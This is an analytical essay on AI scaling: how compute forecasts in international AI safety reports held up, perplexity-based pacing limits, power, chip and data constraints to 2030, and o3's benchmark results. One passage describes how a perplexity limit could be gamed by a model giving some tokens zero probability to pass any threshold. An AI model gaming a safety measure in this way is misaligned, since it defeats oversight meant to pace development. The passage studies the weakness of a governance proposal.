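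Larger models can also be worse at some tasks. For example, they were more likely than smaller models to repeat the usual ending of a well-known phrase when asked for a different ending. Some of these declines may reverse at still larger scales.

### What changed in the 2025 Report

The change from "40 to 100" to "roughly 100" may not mean a higher forecast, because the baseline is unclear. The 2025 Report's summary compares the models of late 2026 with "2023's most compute-intensive models", while the chapter compares them with GPT-4. Outside estimates suggest that Google's Gemini Ultra took over twice as much compute as GPT-4, which would make these different baselines. A hundred times GPT-4's compute would then be only about 40 times Gemini Ultra's, the bottom of the earlier range.

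The estimate of efficiency growth rose from a range of 1.5 to 3 times a year to a single figure of 3, which the 2025 Report marked as more uncertain than the others. Over three years, that rate gives a factor of 27. Combined with 100 times the compute, it would increase effective compute about 2,700-fold, which is above the top of the range implied in 2024. The 2025 Report did not repeat the earlier multi-year figure for efficiency, so a reader would have to do this calculation to notice the increase.

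The Interim Report gave fourfold and 2.5-fold growth rates for "training", and the 2025 Report relabelled them as rates for "pre-training". By then, companies had begun to get large gains from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. The forecast still referred to training compute. The 2025 Report also extended it to 10,000 times by 2030, an increase that would depend on chips, power and money.

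### Scoring the forecast

To check the forecast, we need the training compute of the largest model of 2023 and of the largest model of late 2026. AI companies often don't disclose these figures, so outsiders estimate them from whatever information they can find, such as the number of chips and the length of the training run.

The research organisation Epoch AI supplied the data for the reports' compute charts. It estimates training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The figure for Inflection-2 comes from its developer.

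| Model of 2023 | Training compute (FLOP) | 40 to 100 times as much | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ | 25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |

Gemini Ultra is the fairest baseline, since the forecast was about the most compute-intensive models and not the best documented ones. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Grok 4 followed 19 months later with ten times the compute. Growth of fourfold a year would have given nine times. Counting only disclosed figures for 2023 is too generous, because it puts Grok 4 in the forecast range almost a year and a half early.

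In the middle of 2025, training compute was therefore on course to reach the forecast range. If the trend had continued for the remaining 17 months, the largest models would now use about 70 times the training compute of Gemini Ultra, which is near the middle of the range. Compute would fall below the range only if growth had slowed to less than about 2.7-fold a year.

The public record cannot settle whether the trend did continue. The Interim Report puts the likely error in estimates of training compute at up to a factor of two, or up to a factor of five for newer models such as GPT-4, whose developers did not disclose the figure. The forecast is about a ratio, so errors in both numbers affect it. If the estimated ratio were 70, the true ratio could in the worst case be as low as 3 or as high as 1,750, with both estimates off by a factor of five in opposite directions. If the two errors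 are unrelated, a range of about 7 to 700 is more reasonable, and it would be narrower if the same method erred in the same direction both times. Even so, an outside estimate could not distinguish a ratio of 40 from one of 100, or either from 30.

The projection was sensible, and the evidence up to mid-2025 supports it. Whether it holds for the end of 2026 can't be firmly established until developers publish their figures, if they ever do. The forecast of a 3- to 20-fold gain in efficiency is even harder to check, because that requires comparing old and new training methods at the same level of performance, and the newest methods are trade secrets.

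### What a count of pre-training compute leaves out

The 2024 report hinted that training compute might not remain the best thing to measure. According to the report, many post-training techniques raised a benchmark score more than using five times the training compute would have, and in some cases more than using twenty times as much. These techniques also cost much less than training a new model.

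Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, though the timing only suggests that these caused it. But by the estimates above, training compute grew at about its old rate over much of the same period, so faster growth in compute is unlikely to be the main explanation.

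Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should share such measurements and use them in common safety standards. He thinks AI companies mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

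The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Newer models have gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

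These measurements bear on the compute forecast because loss reflects both the amount of compute and how efficiently developers use it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain up to GPT-6.2 was very large.

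If this reading is right, OpenAI's main models did not follow anything like the smooth curve in the reports. The industry's largest training runs may still have followed it, since a company can train a huge model and then sell a smaller one that costs less to run. The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

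OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the broader proposal on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity is one possible measure of those limits.

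Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

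OpenAI's own models make the point well. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes. A Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives a fuller set of the figures:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
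|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7, their loss stayed almost the same while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

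Kaplan makes a strong case against using loss as the only measure, but Pachocki had not really proposed that. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he had already acknowledged that neglecting advances outside pre-training was a weakness. He also conceded that comparing companies would be difficult. The two published curves illustrate this, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

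The more serious disagreement is about what companies would do under a limit. Kaplan argues it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the time finding better training methods. Thomas Larsen and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share the second worry. If companies kept discovering improvements they were not allowed to use, anyone who broke the limit or stole the methods could catch up very quickly.

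The measure can also be manipulated. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick. The three still support the proposal as a start, and think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

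Loss seems a better measure for tracking progress than the count of training operations that the reports used. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in a personal capacity, in remarks that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes. The employee said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations does not capture. Loss would reflect those gains, at least in pre-training.

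A forecast of training compute would not show which skills to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The Interim Report gave the same caveat about scaling laws, and it still holds after two and a half more years of data. It is also unclear how much further post-training can go without better pre-trained models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

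## Whether computing power can keep growing until 2030

The 2025 Report extended its forecast of training compute beyond 2026, projecting that if trends continued, developers would by 2030 train models with 10,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2023. A single such training run would draw several gigawatts (GW) of electricity, about as much as several nuclear reactors generate, and would need chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The Report therefore considered whether there would be enough electricity, chips, data and money.

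### From a list of obstacles to "likely feasible"

The Interim Report listed limited data, chip production, high costs and local electricity supply as obstacles to growth in computing power, but did not estimate how far growth could go before it met them. However, it noted that a company had recently bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt (MW) electricity supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's.

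The 960 MW was the most Amazon could draw under its contract with the nuclear plant next door. It was buying only 300 MW, and two utilities were trying to keep it from buying more, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study published in August 2024.

The 2025 Report was more definite, mainly because of that study. It called 10,000-fold growth in computing power "likely feasible", depending on investment and policy, but said the pace was more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s.

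In section 1.3 of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues still thought that neither energy nor chip production would stop growth before about 2030. They were less sure whether investors would keep paying. They wrote that the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing resources, and they expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. They also raised their estimate of the power that the largest run of 2030 would need from 1–5 GW to 4–16 GW.

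Their figures for 2030 don't agree with each other, however. The key points at the start of the section mention 125-fold growth by 2030. The main text says that fivefold growth a year would give roughly 3,000 times today's compute, and a technical supplement repeats the figure of 10,000 times GPT-4. Three years of fivefold growth give 125 and five years give 3,125, so the first two figures may come from the same rate over different periods. If "today" means Grok 4, the largest model with a public estimate, the three figures are far apart:

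| Figure in the 2026 Report | Training compute in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times today's | 6 × 10²⁸ | 3,000 |
| 10,000 times GPT-4's | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| 3,000 times today's | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 75,000 |

The middle figure is the best supported, because it is the one that Epoch AI tested.

### The four constraints

Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four possible limits would allow in 2030. Each estimate is an 80% confidence interval, meaning Epoch AI saw a one-in-five chance that the true value would fall outside it.

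| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a model that could barely write a coherent paragraph. They expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. The low end of their range for power would allow only 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, so their estimates left a real chance that growth would fall well short of 10,000 times.

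### Power

The 960 MW site shows how to get from megawatts to FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts once cooling, networking and other equipment are included. The site could therefore run about 565,000 of them. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, the total is

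565,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is 100 times GPT-4's compute, as the Interim Report said.

A 5 GW campus in 2030 would have only about five times as much power, but Epoch AI expected it to support a training run 100 times larger, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The difference comes from three assumptions. Chips would do four times as much work per watt, developers would switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and the run would last 300 days instead of 100. Together with the extra power, these multiply compute by about 125. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because a company that trains one model for 300 days cannot use the better methods it discovers during the run.

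To estimate how much power one company could get, the researchers started with the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 GW in 2024 and would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary internet services and cloud computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 GW. The company would probably have to spread the run over several sites, since few places can supply more than 5 GW.

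The 80% looks too high, because Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power use is split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users. If only a third of the company's capacity went into the run, its power would fall from 8 GW to a little over 3 GW, about two-thirds of what the 5 GW example needs. The run would still use thousands of times as much computing power as GPT-4's training did.

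### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 16 million H100 chips six months at 8-bit precision. A single company might get a fifth of the world's supply, so total supply would have to be something like 100 million H100s, or any mix of chips with the same computing power. The industry expected to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Making the silicon for those 2 million chips would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and its central estimate was that there would be enough chips for a training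 run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is 45,000 times GPT-4. Both full editions of the report cite the study for a figure of 100,000 times, which is within the study's range but about twice its central estimate.

### Delays between chips

Even with unlimited chips, there is a limit to how fast a training run can go. The model processes its data in batches and updates its weights after each one, so one batch must finish before the next can start. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results at each layer. Larger models have more layers, so each batch takes longer. Developers can compensate by putting more data into each batch, but beyond a certain size, bigger batches help very little.

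With delays of 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, the largest training run that could finish in nine months would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers adds further delay, but even the low end of the final estimated range is 15 times the training compute projected for 2030.

A very large training run could be spread across distant data centres. If an 11,000 km ring of cable connected data centres across the United States, data would need 110 milliseconds to travel for each update. A 300-day run could still fit in about 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A company that cannot get 5 GW of power in one place can therefore combine several smaller sites.

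The 2025 Report was more pessimistic about this constraint. It cited estimates that delays and limits on moving data would rule out training runs 10,000 to 10 million times larger than GPT-4's. The bottom of that range is the size the report projected for 2030.

### The data shortage

By a common rule of thumb, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. At six operations per token for each parameter, the compute C for D tokens is

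C = 6 × D × D/20 = 0.3 D².

Training with a hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the data, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires about 820 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A developer that trained only on text, and used it only once, would run out of data before reaching the projected compute.

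Bengio and colleagues gave a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and said that training datasets were approaching this limit. Much of the difference probably comes from quality, since developers discard most of the text they collect from the web. But 10 trillion tokens cannot be a hard limit on training, because by the formula above they would support only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 17 times as much.

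The simplest remedy for a shortage of training text is to use the same text more than once. Developers commonly trained language models on each text only once, but Bengio cited evidence in 2024 that four passes are worth about as much as four times the data, with smaller benefits after that. Four passes over the whole indexed web would be more than enough for the 2030 projection. But if developers first discarded 80% of the web as poor quality, four passes over the rest would be worth 400 trillion tokens, enough for only a quarter of the required compute.

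**Images, video and sound.** The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI guessed that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, or roughly 400 trillion in total. Together with the text, that would be just enough data. But the guess is very rough, with a plausible range of 2 to 290 tokens, and it is unclear how much models learn about reasoning from video. The best evidence that one kind of data can stand in for another is that training on computer code improved models' performance on ordinary language as much as doubling the language data would have.

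Models can also produce their own training data, known as synthetic data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can write a thousand solutions to a programming problem, and developers can run them all and keep the ones that work.

Generating training data with an existing model seems to take a manageable amount of compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a new model with ten times the compute of its current one. The new model needs to learn from data as good as the output of a model trained with that much compute. Epoch AI estimated that the current model can reach this quality by working step by step, which takes about ten times the usual compute per answer. Generating the data would then take about as much compute as the training, so the total would double. The researchers called this speculative because nobody had shown that it works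 for pre-training a leading model.

The main danger of training models on model-generated data is model collapse, in which errors build up as each generation learns from the previous one's output. Mixing in human-written data and filtering for quality may prevent it. According to Bengio and colleagues, by 2026 developers were training models on millions of reasoning chains that the models had generated themselves, so the remedy works in mathematics and programming. It is much less certain to work in a field like medical research, where checking an answer can take months of experiments.

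A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop growth before 2030, though it may change what models are good at. If most new data comes from problems with checkable answers, we should expect the fastest progress on those problems.

### Whether anyone will pay

The study tested what was physically possible and largely set aside who would pay. Later spending gives some idea of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s in the spring of 2026 and had cost about $35 billion. At that price, 16 million H100-equivalents would cost $800 billion. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as the study assumed, the price would fall to about $200 billion by 2030.

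In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues called investments on this scale a bet on uncertain returns. Many businesses were struggling to adopt AI, and companies that earned too little from it might sharply cut their spending. Growth in training compute would then slow substantially.

This has not happened so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also gives an estimate from May that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Such demand eases the worry about returns, but it also gives companies a reason to use their chips for serving paying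 customers instead of training.

The source of the money is changing, however. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, the Interim Report had based its view that large companies could afford much bigger runs on those companies' own cash. Growth now depends more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds faster than a company can finish a data centre. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. I find that convincing for the next year or two, but it is little evidence about 2029.

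### Getting connected to the grid

The grid is a bigger obstacle to supplying electricity than building power plants. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that even if AI companies had to pay for all their own power, it would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

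Companies have partly avoided the queue by generating power on site. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, used mobile generators because the local grid could not supply its 280 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The grid has not visibly slowed the largest projects. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every 13 months between 2019 and 2025.

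AI's total power use has also exceeded the projection in the reports. The Interim Report cited a projection of at least 70 terawatt-hours in 2026, about as much electricity as Austria uses, and the 2026 Report repeated the comparison. Seventy terawatt-hours a year is an average of 8 GW. By January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI put the figure in the tens of gigawatts.

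Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger data centres might take much longer to build. Colossus took 122 days, but sites that need over a gigawatt typically take years. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana was not due until late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. A company that wants such a site has to commit the money long before it knows how well the previous generation of models will sell.

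Companies have since built data centres faster than the pace assumed in this argument. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about three years after work began.

Political and regulatory obstacles could also delay power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines, though Epoch AI thought government support for AI might ease these obstacles. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation as one of the more credible reasons growth might slow before 2030, along with a change in investors' mood and shortages of chips or energy.

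### Diminishing returns

Companies might also stop scaling up because larger models are no longer worth the money. The 2026 Report gave the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved in line with scaling laws.

DeepMind's formula for loss quantifies the concern. For a model trained as efficiently as possible with GPT-4's compute, it gives a loss of about 1.84. A hundred times the compute lowers that to 1.76, and 10,000 times lowers it to 1.73. The second hundredfold increase takes far more compute than the first but reduces loss by only about half as much.

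Equal drops in loss don't seem to be equally valuable, which weakens this argument. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after a fairly small further drop in loss. Businesses pay for tasks that a model completes, and a model that predicts text slightly better may complete many more of them. GPT-4.5 is also weaker evidence than it seemed in February, because OpenAI has gone back to improving its pre-training.

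*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, combines several of these doubts. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time natural text runs out. In that case, repeating the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

Even so, such a slowdown would come too late to change the outlook for 2030 much, though it would matter much more for the 2030s. The largest data centre is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If the size of the largest data centre then grew by only 40% a year, about 3.5 times slower than the recent rate on a logarithmic scale, it would reach 8.6 million by mid-2030. That would be enough for a six-month training run a little over 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

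### Where growth stands at the end of 2026

Grok 4 took about 25 times GPT-4's compute in July 2025. To reach 10,000 times by the end of 2030, the largest runs would have to grow about threefold a year from there. The inputs have recently grown at these rates:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times |
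| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times |

The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 earlier systems, found a slower doubling time of nine months. Power capacity can grow more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. The two rates in the table imply that computing power per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year, slightly more than the 1.28-fold that the 2024 study assumed.

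The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI expected to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. By the same calculation as for the 960 MW site, it could complete a training run 190 times the size of GPT-4's in 100 days, or twice that size with 8-bit arithmetic. Growth towards a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would reach about 100 times at the end of 2026, so the hardware is ahead of that pace.

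Chip sales are growing more slowly than the largest training runs would need to grow, but this is not yet a problem. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If one company held a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to grow by only about 50% a year for that company to have 20 million by mid-2030. Sales growth has fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

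Growth in chip sales will almost certainly have to slow at some point. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. Even with the efficiency gains the study assumed, these would need nearly 300 GW, well over half of the average power the United States generated in 2023. This supports the study's view that electricity will become the limit before chips do, and makes the 2026 Report's 3,000-fold figure look much less realistic than 10,000 times GPT-4.

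In the spring of 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, which was below the path to 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The path had by then passed about 40 times GPT-4. The capacity for training was above the path, since the New Carlisle site alone could by then have completed a run nearly five times as large as Grok 4's in 100 days. Either companies had done larger runs that outsiders couldn't estimate, or they preferred to use their chips for other things.

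## The o3 results and the rise of reasoning models

On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after work on the text of the 2025 Report ended, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model. It was too late to include them in the chapters, so the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a page about them at the front. He wrote that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, and that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He also wrote that, on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

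The chapters after that page attributed progress mainly to growth in training compute. Bengio thought the o3 results pointed to a second source, inference scaling, which means letting a trained model use more compute on a problem before it answers. He cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 handled real work, especially open-ended tasks, and that a model that computes for longer costs more to use.

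### The scores and what became of them

ARC-AGI, the test that surprised Bengio, is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and memorised facts help little because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

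FrontierMath has hundreds of original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. AIME is a contest for strong American school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a real bug report from an open-source program and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the graduate-level science test.

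| Test | Before o3 | o3 in December 2024 | o3 as released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 32% (o1) | 75.7% to 87.5% | 41% to 53% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (best earlier model) | 25.2% | about 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% | 83.3% |

Most of the December figures come from OpenAI's broadcast, as recorded in Willison's *Live blog* (2024). Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* adds the scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench, and Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3 o4 mini reasoning AI model* gives the April scores for SWE-bench and GPQA.

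The released model did almost as well as the December one on three of the tests and much worse on the two that had made the news. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was a different model, tuned for chat and products and given less compute per answer. The December version had also trained on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, so the format was familiar to it even though the test puzzles were new. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that came out in March 2025, the released o3 scored under 3%.

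ARC Prize ran the December model at two settings. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the more expensive one. A hundred puzzles took 33.5 million tokens at the first setting and 5.7 billion at the second. Both work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the length of a short novel, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 172 times the compute raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved the failures.

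The cost of this is uncertain because OpenAI never sold the model. ARC Prize has revised its estimates twice and now assumes a price of $80 per million tokens. At that price, a puzzle cost $26 at the cheaper setting and $4,560 at the more expensive one, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an original cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting, but ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772. The larger figure seems to be left over from an earlier revision, since 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost about $8,900.

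Epoch AI, which built the FrontierMath test, scored the released o3 at about 10%, below the 25% OpenAI had claimed, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Different questions may explain part of the gap. OpenAI seems to have used a version with 180 problems and Epoch AI a later one with 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had also commissioned the test, and Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not communicated this clearly enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, and that Epoch AI kept a separate set private.

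There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Still, OpenAI produced the 25% result itself, on a test it had paid for, with a model that was not for sale. The test also had errors in 42% of its problems. After Epoch AI corrected them in June 2026, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Bengio's inference from these results has held up better than the results themselves. No model on sale in spring 2025 had the scores he cited. But progress remained fast, in large part because of reasoning models. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main part of the corrected FrontierMath and 88% on its hardest problems.

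### Chains of thought

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary model answers "a sugar cube" and then makes up reasons why each line fits. A reasoning model first goes through the clues, then checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against them and settles on coffee.

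Each token a model writes involves another pass through its network, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering can do far more computation than one that answers immediately. Prompting models to work step by step had already provided some of this benefit.

Errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never detects a mistake, it will complete a chain of 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Two studies that Bengio cited in the 2025 Report found that error rates grew even faster with the number of steps than this sort of calculation predicts. A long chain is only useful if the model can detect that its reasoning has gone wrong and go back. Prompting alone did not make models good at this.

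### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, according to OpenAI (2025), but it has not published the details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method along with its model R1 in January 2025.

DeepSeek's procedure starts with a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests. The model makes a group of attempts, say 16. The program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

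advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It then repeats this with other problems for thousands of rounds.

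The model can learn to reason well without being shown examples of good reasoning. If it reaches the correct answer more often when it checks its work, the training makes checking more common. DeepSeek tested this on R1-Zero, a version that had no human-written examples of reasoning in this stage of its training. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for that. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start for R1 itself.

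If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

### Many attempts and one answer

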